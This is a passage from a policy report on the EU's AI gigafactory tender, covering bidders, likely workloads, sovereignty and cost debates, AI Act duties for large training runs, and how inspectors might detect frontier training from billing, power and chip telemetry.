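Bidders have named their investors and suppliers much more readily than their customers. Open Future points out that the tender calls for letters of intent, memoranda of understanding and signed contracts as evidence of demand. These documents are usually confidential. The clearest public commitment comes from the French government, which plans to order €100 million of computing time for public administrations, including research bodies and hospitals. None of the companies in the table is known for training frontier models.

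### Why Lot 1 bidders got more time

Governments needed more time to commit their share of the money for Lot 1, in which five countries want to host a medium-sized site and eight others plan to contribute. Lot 2 involves only its five potential hosts.

National budget calendars made the original timetable difficult. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU said that a state without a finished 2026 budget could make a provisional commitment, but had to confirm it six weeks before bids closed. Under the original deadline of 12 November, states had to confirm by 1 October, when most parliaments are still debating the next year's budget. If EuroHPC JU still applies the six-week rule, the new Lot 1 deadline moves that date to 24 December, by which time most governments should know what they can spend.

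The European AI Forum, an industry group, had warned about the problem in a March letter to EuroHPC's governing board and the Commission, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). The group pointed out that some countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets, and that states had to sign contracts for any EU recovery money by June 2026 and pay it out by August. The EuroHPC Regulation allows states to use the recovery fund for gigafactories, but the tender opened on 30 July, so they could hardly have done so unless the Commission found a way around those dates.

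The extension suggests that some governments struggled to commit even the €100 million for a medium site on time. It does not measure how much their universities and companies want the computing power.

### Likely workloads

#### Frontier training by European developers

Mistral, the French company that develops Europe's best-known language models, is the most obvious candidate for a large training run. It had help from a public machine at the start. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Italy, as well as the American cloud company CoreWeave.

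Mistral has since moved towards its own infrastructure. In June 2025, it and NVIDIA announced a cloud service whose first phase would have 18,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips at a data centre south of Paris. If these are GB200s, they count as about 62,000 H100-equivalents under the tender's scores, well above the 40,000 that a large gigafactory must have when it opens. Mistral planned to have this capacity years before the first gigafactory could be ready. In early 2026, it announced a €1.2 billion investment in computing in Sweden.

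Mistral's training runs have also been small compared with a gigafactory. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Mistral did not say how long this took, but 90 days at 40% utilisation would give about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A large gigafactory that opened at the minimum size could run about 13 such runs at once. Mistral's next models will probably need more compute, but it would have to be many times more to require a whole gigafactory.

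A developer with its own data centre might still rent part of a gigafactory, because it sometimes needs extra chips for a few months and renting them is cheaper than building enough capacity for peak demand. Smaller developers without their own sites have a stronger reason to rent, although some specialised companies prefer their own machines. The German translation company DeepL, for example, installed a cluster of NVIDIA chips in Sweden in 2025.

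#### Fine-tuning

Many companies don't need to train a large model from scratch because they can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further on their own data. A hospital group might use medical reports, and a manufacturer might use maintenance records.

This takes very little computing power by gigafactory standards. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 400 billion parameters on a billion tokens:

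6 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

A rack of 72 GB300 chips at 40% utilisation would finish the fine-tuning job in about nine hours. A Lot 2 site that opened with 8,800 of these chips could complete more than 300 such jobs a day. Many of a gigafactory's customers may therefore use it for fine-tuning, but their jobs are unlikely to take up all of its computing capacity.

#### Inference

Inference is a better candidate, because demand for it continues as long as people use a model. A bank that builds an assistant for its staff might fine-tune the model twice a year but run it all day. Public buyers will also use a lot of inference, since 40% to 50% of their initial hours are for ready-made AI services.

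The bids also suggest that the gigafactories may be used more for running AI models than for training them. The telecoms operators in the bids already sell services to thousands of businesses and public bodies, and could add AI to what they offer. A project with sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia could spread users' requests among them much more easily than it could spread one training run.

#### Resale by cloud companies

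The largest single customers may be American cloud companies. Data centre developers in Europe already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because these contracts give the developers a faster return on investment. Open Future cites the Commission's impact assessment for the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act for this point.

The Sines data centre that supplies Microsoft shows how large this demand is. Epoch AI expects it to reach 470,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027. At their final minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would total 600,000 by the tender's measure, but only about 336,000 by Epoch AI's measure if they used GB300s. One private project for one American company could therefore have more computing power than the whole programme requires.

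An American cloud company could use its block for its own services or rent it to an AI developer for training. But the leading American developers have much larger sites at home, so they would have little reason to train their biggest models in a gigafactory. They would have more reason to run finished models there for European customers, who may want their data to stay nearby.

Inference seems the most likely main use in the first few years, and cloud companies will probably hold some of the largest blocks of capacity. Training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more are plausible, because a few thousand chips are enough. A run that used most of a gigafactory's chips for months seems much less likely, unless a European developer grows very quickly or several governments jointly finance a model.

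### Sovereignty and subsidy

The Commission mainly argues that Europe should not depend on other countries for the computing power behind its AI. European start-ups that need thousands of chips usually rent them from American companies, which can raise prices or come under pressure from their own government. In her State of the Union speech in September 2025, von der Leyen said gigafactories would help start-ups develop, train and deploy their next models. The Commission also presents public funding as a way to attract private investors by making the projects less risky for them, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

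The tender includes some technical demands that support the sovereignty argument. EuroHPC JU expects each site to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of opening, open-source where possible. It also encourages bidders to introduce European chips in Phase 2, but leaves them to judge whether those chips are good enough. In the meantime, the chips will be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

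#### Will Europe still depend on American companies?

Open Future argues that the scheme could reinforce the dependence it is supposed to reduce. European demand may be too small to fill the sites at first, so consortia will seek large American cloud companies as customers. Public money would then guarantee part of the revenue of sites that mainly serve those companies.

In the tender, EuroHPC JU accepts that a site may begin with a few large customers, but asks each bidder for a timetable for attracting more European users and a plan for managing the risk of relying on so few. This is a reasonable approach if European demand grows as expected, but the tender sets no minimum share for European customers in case it doesn't.

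In a March letter, the European AI Forum, whose members include the German AI association KI Bundesverband, asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company had a dominant or controlling position. It also wanted evaluators to assess whether such a company's involvement would create a lasting dependence. EuroHPC JU partly met the first request by requiring EU control of the company that leads each consortium. But an American company can still be by far the largest customer, and could influence an operator that relies on its payments without owning any of the site.

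A gigafactory with an American anchor customer would still leave Europe with the building, the power connection and the trained staff when the contract ended. A European customer could then take over the space, but would probably have to pay for new chips because the existing ones would be several years old.

#### Is there enough demand to justify the cost?

Open Future also doubts whether European AI needs sites of this size. It argues that building them steers companies and researchers towards very large models when they might otherwise have focused on smaller ones. *Built for Purpose?*, a 2025 paper from the Berlin think tank interface, makes the related argument that Europe should start from the demand it wants to serve and design the sites around it.

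Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded an AI institute at Spain's national research council, questions whether gigafactories are viable. In *Ramon López de Mántaras, experto en Inteligencia Artificial* (Castaño, 2026), he says a gigafactory is much more like a petrochemical plant than a car factory.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, found in 2024 that the Commission did not systematically monitor the results of its AI investments. That was before the gigafactory plan existed. The tender partly addresses this problem, because the public bodies pay only after a technical audit confirms that a site is ready. But the audit can't show whether anyone needs the computing time.

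The Commission's best answer to doubts about cost is that private investors carry most of the risk. If a consortium misjudges demand, its shareholders and lenders lose money first. The public bodies can still lose money, because they have to pay for five years of computing time even if ministries, universities and start-ups don't use it all. If many hours went unused or were resold at a loss, the purchase would in effect subsidise the consortium.

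Some bidders also seem able to build without EU help. Heise online reported that Deutsche Telekom had announced a centre with at least 10,000 chips alongside its gigafactory plans. The Schwarz Group began work in 2025 on an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, with room for up to 100,000 AI chips. If companies like these would build anyway, the public money mainly buys computing time and some influence over how they run the site. Other groups may depend more on public money, since at least two consortia considered dropping out when they thought the EU might make the projects much smaller.

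### Do gigafactories take resources from academic computing?

Gigafactories do not take time on existing machines, because they add new chips and EuroHPC's supercomputers keep their current rules for allocating time. If start-ups moved from those supercomputers to a gigafactory, researchers could even gain some of the hours the start-ups freed up.

The effect on research budgets is harder to judge. The 2021 law on EuroHPC capped the EU's contribution at about €3.1 billion, and the cap is now about €4.1 billion. The increase is almost the same as the €1 billion of EU money for the first phase of the gigafactories, which suggests that the EU added money for them rather than taking it from EuroHPC's supercomputers. But EuroHPC's funding comes from wider EU programmes, including Horizon Europe, which also pays for research grants. The increase could therefore leave less money for other projects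 in those programmes.

Researchers might also have got more computing power if governments had spent the same money on public supercomputers. If every project receives its full funding, the EU and the states will spend at least €2 billion in Phase 1. At €2 per H100-equivalent hour, this buys:

€2 billion ÷ €2 = 1 billion hours

1 billion hours ÷ 43,800 hours in five years ≈ 22,800 H100-equivalents

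That is slightly less than one JUPITER, which cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. At €1 an hour, the public would pay as much as four JUPITERs cost and get the equivalent of almost two. The two approaches would cost roughly the same at about €0.50 an hour.

The comparison is a little unfair to the gigafactories. Their price includes software and support that JUPITER's users may have to provide for themselves, and the consortium has to pay for a new building and attract private lenders. A public supercomputer also doesn't need to make a profit. Still, buying time in a gigafactory would be an expensive way to give researchers more chips, if that were the only aim.

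Some research organisations have joined the gigafactory bids. AION's partners include GENCI, which buys France's national supercomputers, and the computer science institute Inria. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich was to operate a site in a Bavarian proposal. These organisations may hope to secure computing time for their researchers, and GENCI and the Leibniz centre also know how to run very large machines. CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, has campaigned since 2018 for a publicly funded "CERN for AI", which would be very different from a gigafactory despite von der Leyen's comparison.

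Gigafactories and research supercomputers are more likely to compete for money after 2027. The second phase of the gigafactories could take up to €4 billion from the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Supercomputers usually last five or six years, so JUPITER, which opened in 2025, will need replacing in the same period. If governments don't increase total funding, they may have to choose between buying a new research machine and expanding a gigafactory.

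The United States is also combining public research computing with private investment, but it places the machines at government laboratories. In October 2025, the Department of Energy, NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Using the tender's score for the GB200, Solstice would have about 344,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the final minimum for a large gigafactory. The department also agreed a partnership with AMD for two systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Under that partnership, the companies supply machines and capital, the laboratory hosts the machines, and the two sides share the computing time. An American research laboratory could therefore host commercial training too, but its own staff would be on site. A gigafactory's public customers will rely on the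 consortium to run the machines.

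## What duties does EU law place on a frontier training run in a gigafactory?

Nearly all the duties fall on the company that develops the model. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a company that expects training to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to offer the model in the EU must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and keep the model secure. The Act does not require a data centre's operator to report or refuse a large training run, or to record its size. If a company trains a model in a gigafactory but never offers it in the EU, the Act may not apply to the model at all.

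### Which models count

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as recruitment software, and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the Omnibus did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

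Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather does not count, however much computing power its training takes. The university group from the earlier examples would therefore have no duties under these rules.

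The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. A training run using a full gigafactory could reach that threshold in days. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category if it judges the model to be equally capable or influential.

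The threshold applies to all the computing power that goes into a model, wherever the developer gets it. The developer must count the computing used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including data it throws away. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. It can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach the new one, so a model can be more capable than you would expect from its official total.

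Every operation counts equally toward the threshold, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips.

These rules will not apply to most companies that fine-tune someone else's model in a gigafactory. The European Commission normally treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the fine-tuning job calculated earlier, at 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, is less than a thousandth of that threshold.

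### What the model's provider must do

The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In a consortium such as EUROPA, the provider is usually the coordinator. If a ministry paid a company to train a national model and then released it under the ministry's name, the ministry would be the provider.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model's training compute has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The details it requests do not include the data centre's name.

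| Duty | Model provider | Gigafactory operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, normally before the run | No |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Yes, from the start of the main training run | No |
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes | No, but cybersecurity law may require it to report attacks to national authorities |
| Protect the model and the infrastructure | Yes | Yes, under its EuroHPC contract and any agreement with the customer |
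| Screen customers | No | Yes, under the tender |
| Report on usage | No | Yes, once a year, for Union access time |

The security duty is harder to meet in a rented data centre. A provider must protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model, but the gigafactory's operator controls the building and the network. The provider would therefore need security commitments in its contract with the operator. If someone stole the model's parameters from the gigafactory's storage, the provider would have to report it, because the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, treats such theft as a serious incident. The provider would therefore also need the operator to warn it promptly of any breach.

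A provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk because it is not among the most advanced. This argument could become important at gigafactories because the European Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Rough estimates suggest that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use only about 3% of the computing power used for the leading models of 2026, so its provider might have a good case by 2029. But the provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument.

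Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of more detailed measures. Those that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means, and they may receive more requests for information. Until the Digital Omnibus removed the power in July, the Commission could have approved a code and so given it general validity across the EU. The Code therefore remains a way to demonstrate compliance rather than a separate law.

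### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the market. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It had held such discussions with providers during the previous year, and most of the relevant companies had signed the Code.

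Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office can ask for access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. An evaluation could therefore involve a gigafactory, but the Commission would address its demand to the model's provider. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

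These powers mainly help the AI Office deal with a dangerous model before or after release. None of them expressly allows the office to stop a training run. The office might try to require a pause to reduce risk, but a provider could challenge that in court.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office power to enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model, or AI built into a very large online platform. This does not give inspectors a general right to enter a gigafactory because someone is training a model there. In the Act, "operator" means a provider, deployer, importer or similar company, not whoever runs the computers.

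A shortage of staff may also limit enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, around when the first gigafactories might reach full size.

### Does the site operator have to report anything?

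Under the AI Act, a company that only rents out chips has no duty to find out how many FLOP a customer uses. Its billing records will show how many chips the customer used and for how long, but it does not have to convert these records into FLOP or send them to the AI Office. It can turn down a customer, but the Act does not require it to refuse large training runs.

The operator would itself become a provider, with the same duties as any other developer, if it trained a general-purpose model and sold it as one of the gigafactory's ready-made AI services. Hosting a model that another company had already placed on the market would not normally make it a provider.

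In the tender, EuroHPC JU requires each gigafactory project to comply with the AI Act. This does not obviously add any duties for the operator, because a site that has no duties under the Act already complies with it. EuroHPC JU also does not set a size above which the operator must report a training run.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could in principle change this, because it would regulate the industry that runs the data centres, but it does not bind anyone yet. The Commission announced it in the AI Continent Action Plan mainly as a way to expand Europe's data centre capacity, which it wanted to at least triple within five to seven years. Expanding capacity doesn't require operators to report training runs, but the European Parliament and the Council could still add such a duty before adopting the law.

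### A start-up trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the Finnish start-up from the earlier example wants to train a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sell it in the EU. EuroHPC JU gives it enough free Union access time for 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the start-up buys the rest from the same gigafactory's commercial share. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit training, the whole run needs about 3,900 GB300 chips for 90 days.

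| Date | AI Office | EuroHPC JU | Site operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2029: the start-up applies for free time | Nothing yet | Who is applying and for how many hours; perhaps a project plan | Nothing yet |
| 1 April: it settles its training plan | The estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the method, by 15 April | Nothing new | The number of chips and the dates, when the start-up books them |
| 1 June: training begins | Progress and risks, if it asks or the start-up volunteers them | Nothing new | Which chips are busy and for how long |
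| 1 July: the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing new, because it already has the estimate | Nothing new | Nothing new, unless it does the calculation itself |
| 30 August: training ends | The results of risk assessments, through reporting or on request | Perhaps a project report, if the governing board requires one | The chips become free |
| 31 January 2030: yearly report is due | Nothing new | Data on the free hours used in 2029 | Nothing new |

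The AI Office would learn about the run first, around six weeks before it began. EuroHPC JU might know the start-up's name earlier, but it would receive its yearly data five months after the run ended, and that data would cover only a sixth of the computing. That sixth is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so EuroHPC JU could not tell from the data alone that the model had passed the threshold.

The operator could work out an upper limit on the run's total compute from the number of chips, but only because the start-up used one site. If the start-up had bought the other hours elsewhere, each operator would have seen only part of the run. Only the start-up must know the total.

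The Commission could compare a provider's notification with a gigafactory's usage data more easily than anyone else, because it runs the AI Office and has seats on EuroHPC's governing board and each gigafactory's Public Governance Body. But the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what providers tell the AI Office, and neither the Commission's guidelines nor the tender requires officials to make the comparison.

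The start-up would have the same duties if it had won its free computing time in a competition for open frontier models. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

### The research exemption

The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) links this exemption to freedom of science. The exemption depends on the model's purpose rather than on who owns the computer. A university could therefore train a very large language model on a gigafactory's commercial share, use it only for research and have no duty to notify. The start-up could not use the exemption for a chatbot it planned to sell, even if it trained the chatbot entirely on free public computing time.

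A second exemption covers product research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission asks for notification before training, but a company could argue that it is still developing its product and owes the AI Office nothing until release.

The Commission's argument is the stronger one if a company already plans to sell its model in the EU, because the Act starts the two-week period when the provider learns that the model will pass the threshold. That wording would achieve little if the duty began only at release. But the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

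### A company trains in the EU but sells elsewhere

The AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Training a model in the EU does not count as placing it on the market. If an American developer rented most of a gigafactory, trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and offered it only in the United States and Asia, the Act would not require the developer to notify the AI Office, evaluate the model or report incidents.

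There are two main ways in which the developer could still come under the Act:

- It might use the model internally. The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.
- Another company might build the model into a product and sell it in the EU. The developer would then be the provider, unless it had clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it had, the other company would take on the duties.

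If neither happened, the AI Office might never hear of the run. The operator would know who the customer was and how many chips it had rented. If the contract needed approval, the Public Governance Body might know about it too.

This is awkward for a site that the EU helps to finance, because the July announcement reproduced by CDE Almería promised that AI technologies developed in gigafactories would follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics. EuroHPC JU could try to secure this through its contracts, but a general commitment to comply with the AI Act does not extend the Act to models outside its scope.

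### Conditions on American chips

Gigafactories that use American chips will also depend on American export law. The US Department of Commerce decides which exports need a licence, and its rules can change quickly. In January 2025, the department announced limits on chip exports to most countries, including Czechia, Greece, Poland and Portugal, all of which now want to host gigafactories. It withdrew the limits that May, shortly before companies had to comply.

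On the same day, the department warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train models for Chinese customers to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This is closer to a check on the training run itself than anything the AI Act requires of an operator. But the test is the model's use and customer, not the size of the run, so an ordinary commercial chatbot for a European or American customer would not raise the same concern.

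In a joint statement on trade with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would try to make exports easier once the requirements were in place. These political commitments place no duties on a gigafactory, but they give EuroHPC JU another reason to insist on careful screening and tight control of the chips.

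The Commission's letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm followed from the trade deal, according to CDE Almería. Such letters do not normally commit a supplier to deliver a set number of chips, and none of the three companies can promise a licence from the American government. The Council of the EU has also allowed EuroHPC JU to negotiate framework contracts for advanced chips, which consortia can choose to use. Those contracts could make supplies more secure, but American export conditions would still apply to the chips.

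## Could an inspector tell frontier training from research at a gigafactory?

An inspector could probably use records the operator already keeps to tell that someone was training a large model and to work out the maximum possible size of the run. Those records would not show whether the model was for research or for sale, because the chips do the same work in both cases. Getting the records might be the harder problem, since the tender restricts access from outside the EU.

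### What the operator can observe

An operator can learn a lot about a job without reading the customer's data. The table shows what different kinds of work typically look like.

| Record | Large training run | Inference | Many small jobs | Scientific simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A large block of chips for weeks or months | Long-term capacity, often adjustable | Small purchases or a shared account | Hours for a named project |
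| Chips allocated together | Thousands | Small groups, each running a copy of the model | One to a few dozen | One to thousands |
| Job length | Weeks or months, with restarts | Continuous | Minutes to days | Hours to weeks, with restarts |
| Network traffic | Heavy, regular exchanges among all the chips | Requests from outside, plus exchanges within each group | Little between jobs | Regular exchanges among the chips |
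| Power | Close to the maximum, with brief regular dips | Varies with demand | Uneven, but averages out | Can be high and regular |
| Billing | Millions of chip-hours for one customer | Can also reach millions | Few per job | Thousands to millions |

The earliest clue is often the number of chips a customer requests on one fast network. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, customers who want many chips connected this way are much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. A cloud company can identify these customers from the data it already uses for billing.

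A simulation, such as a climate model, can look like training because it may also occupy thousands of chips for weeks, exchange data at regular intervals and restart from saved copies. Inference is usually easier to recognise because requests keep arriving from outside, but a company that runs a model over a huge archive of documents has no such traffic and may keep its chips fully busy for a month.

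Some inference is also part of training. Developers use models to generate synthetic data, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. This work can count towards a model's official training compute, even though the chips are running inference. An inspector who counted only what looked like training would therefore underestimate the total for some models.

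Power use gives a rougher picture. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, so its hourly demand resembles that of a large factory, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). The chips also peak together, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power supply spare, compared with about 21% for inference. But a gigafactory will run training and inference at the same time, and mixing them smooths the site's total demand, according to *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026). An inspector could therefore learn little about any one customer from an hourly reading for the whole building.

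#### What billing records can rule out

Billing records are the best way to rule customers out. A GB300 chip can do at most 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so even at full speed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need:

10²⁵ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 560,000 chip-hours

A customer who has used less than this can't have passed the EU's threshold at that site, whatever the job was. Training in 4-bit numbers, which is uncommon, would lower the figure. The university group with the weather model needs only about 64,000 GB300 hours, so an inspector could rule it out without knowing anything about its research.

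This check would leave few customers to examine. A Lot 2 site that opened with 8,800 GB300s would have about 19 million chip-hours to sell every 90 days. At most 34 customers could use 560,000 chip-hours each in that time. If an agreement set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, at most three could reach it. The inspector would have to add up each customer's hours over the whole project, because a training run can continue into the next billing period.

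Billing records are much worse at showing that a customer did pass a limit. The start-up in the earlier example rented 3,900 GB300s for 90 days, or 8.4 million chip-hours, and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running at full speed in 8-bit, the chips could have done 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same hours. They could also have spent the time answering users' questions and done no training at all. To narrow this range, an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing.

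### How well classifiers recognise training

Training leaves a physical trace because it involves more steps than inference. In both, the chips calculate the model's output, but in training they then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. Working backwards takes about twice as much computation as calculating the output. Three studies from 2026 used this difference to identify training, measuring at the chip, at its power cable and at the building's electricity supply.

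Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific computing. Their classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time, without access to the customer's data, code or model.

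Even with this accuracy, an inspector who checked every chip at a gigafactory running mostly inference would wrongly flag many customers. The classifier mislabelled 3.1% of the non-training samples as training, and each sample covered only 30 seconds. Longer observation should help, as would checking only the customers with enough chip-hours to matter.

An inspector may not want to rely on readings from the operator's own software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested an alternative in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered. The moment when the chip updates the model's parameters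 was especially easy to recognise.

However, someone has to install the probe and probably monitor it on site. The experiment used a single card, while a gigafactory would have thousands of chips in racks that are built differently, so inspectors would have to adapt the method and measure only a sample.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one meter on a building's power supply is enough to detect training. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results, about once a second. Power drops by roughly 30% during each exchange, which creates a regular rhythm. The method follows this rhythm even if it gradually speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of openly conducted training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged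 over no more than half a second.

A false-alarm rate of one in a hundred would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run, because each day has 288 five-minute periods. The team therefore also combined the results over a whole day, which cut false alarms to about one in a thousand.

All three teams also tested training that someone had tried to disguise:

- Rahman and Tajdari detected 43% to 87% of it in their hardest tests.
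- Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 98% after improving their classifier.
- Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 87% of runs within a day.

These figures apply only to the disguises each team tried.

The results are good evidence that training looks different from other work, but weaker evidence that the methods would work at a gigafactory. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data because measurements from real sites are proprietary. They based their model of training on published measurements, but had to build the inference model themselves and could not check it against real data. *Governing Through the Cloud* had already warned that older classifiers, which reached about 95% accuracy, might do worse on frontier models in a working data centre.

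#### Why detecting training is not enough

Kimpson and colleagues designed their test for a site whose operator claims to run only inference, where any large training run would be suspicious. A gigafactory will train models openly, so an inspector would learn very little from an alarm. As they acknowledge, their method would also detect permitted fine-tuning and smaller training runs, and it does not show how large each run is. Some other work, including large batches of inference, can have a similar rhythm to training.

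A classifier would therefore be most useful after the billing check. If only three customers had enough chip-hours to exceed a limit, an inspector could try to determine whether each was training and for how much of the time, which is much easier than classifying everything on the site.

None of the three studies covers how to distinguish research from commercial training, and physical measurements probably can't do it. A company training OpenEuroLLM's model on the same chips would have produced the same power use and network traffic as the research consortium. The weather group's work would also count as training, because its forecasting model is a neural network. To learn the purpose of a training run, an inspector would have to read the contract or project plan, or ask the customer.

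### What a gigafactory's operator would know

The operator would have good records for customers it serves directly. In the tender, EuroHPC JU requires staff of the operator or the consortium's lead company to run the main systems from within the EU, including monitoring and the software that assigns jobs to chips. An inspector with access to the scheduling and accounting logs could see how many chips each job used at once, when it started and how often it restarted.

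Bidders also have to supply performance figures for training, including how busy the chips are. EuroHPC JU sets a target of more than 85%. Operators will therefore need tools to measure this, which could also help an inspector estimate the size of a training run. But a chip can be busy 85% of the time and still do far fewer operations than its peak speed allows, so the figure would only narrow the estimate.

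The operator may know much less about anchor customers, which can use their own scheduling software. It might see only how many chips each has and how much power those chips use. An anchor customer with 5,000 GB300s for a year could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation. The operator could not tell from the contract alone whether the customer was doing one training run of that size or running a chatbot service with millions of users.

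The required screening of final users would help, but a list of users would not show how many chips each one had. The consortium could ask anchor customers to report any job above a certain size, although the tender does not require this.

Another option would be a separate power meter for each anchor customer's section. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues could detect the main training run even when it accounted for a fifth of the power used for AI. At a Lot 2 site with 8,800 GB300s, a fifth would be 1,760 chips, which could do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training. One meter for the whole site might therefore be sensitive enough to detect a run above the EU's threshold, but unlike separate meters, it would not show whose run it was.

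### What the required reports cover

The operator's yearly audit report will cover little of this, because the Council of the EU requires the report only for Union access time (Article 12b(17)(l)). The report would also come late. A 90-day training run that began on 1 January would have ended ten months before EuroHPC's governing board received the data.

The public buyers should get some figures more often. According to EuroHPC JU's June slides, the consortium can claim payment every quarter for services delivered, so it will presumably have to show how many hours the buyers used. These figures would still not cover the commercial share.

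The Public Governance Body will regularly monitor the types of users across the whole site, but knowing a user's type tells it little about a training run. A "start-up" could be a company with 50 chips or one with 5,000. EuroHPC JU says the body can also ask about planned changes to the consortium's technical or organisational situation. That might help it notice if a site was turning into one developer's data centre.

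EuroHPC JU might be able to ask for more. Under Article 12b(17)(b), its agreement with the operator must allow "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its strategic interests. EuroHPC JU could argue that this includes knowing who is training very large models on the site. A quarterly list of the largest blocks of chips and how many days each customer held them would take little extra work, because the consortium needs the same figures to bill customers. The AI Office could then compare the list with the compute estimates that developers give it under the AI Act.

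### Could foreign inspectors see the records?

An international agreement on frontier training would probably give foreign inspectors some role. Few governments would accept the EU's word about sites it helps finance, especially since it wants European companies to train frontier models there.

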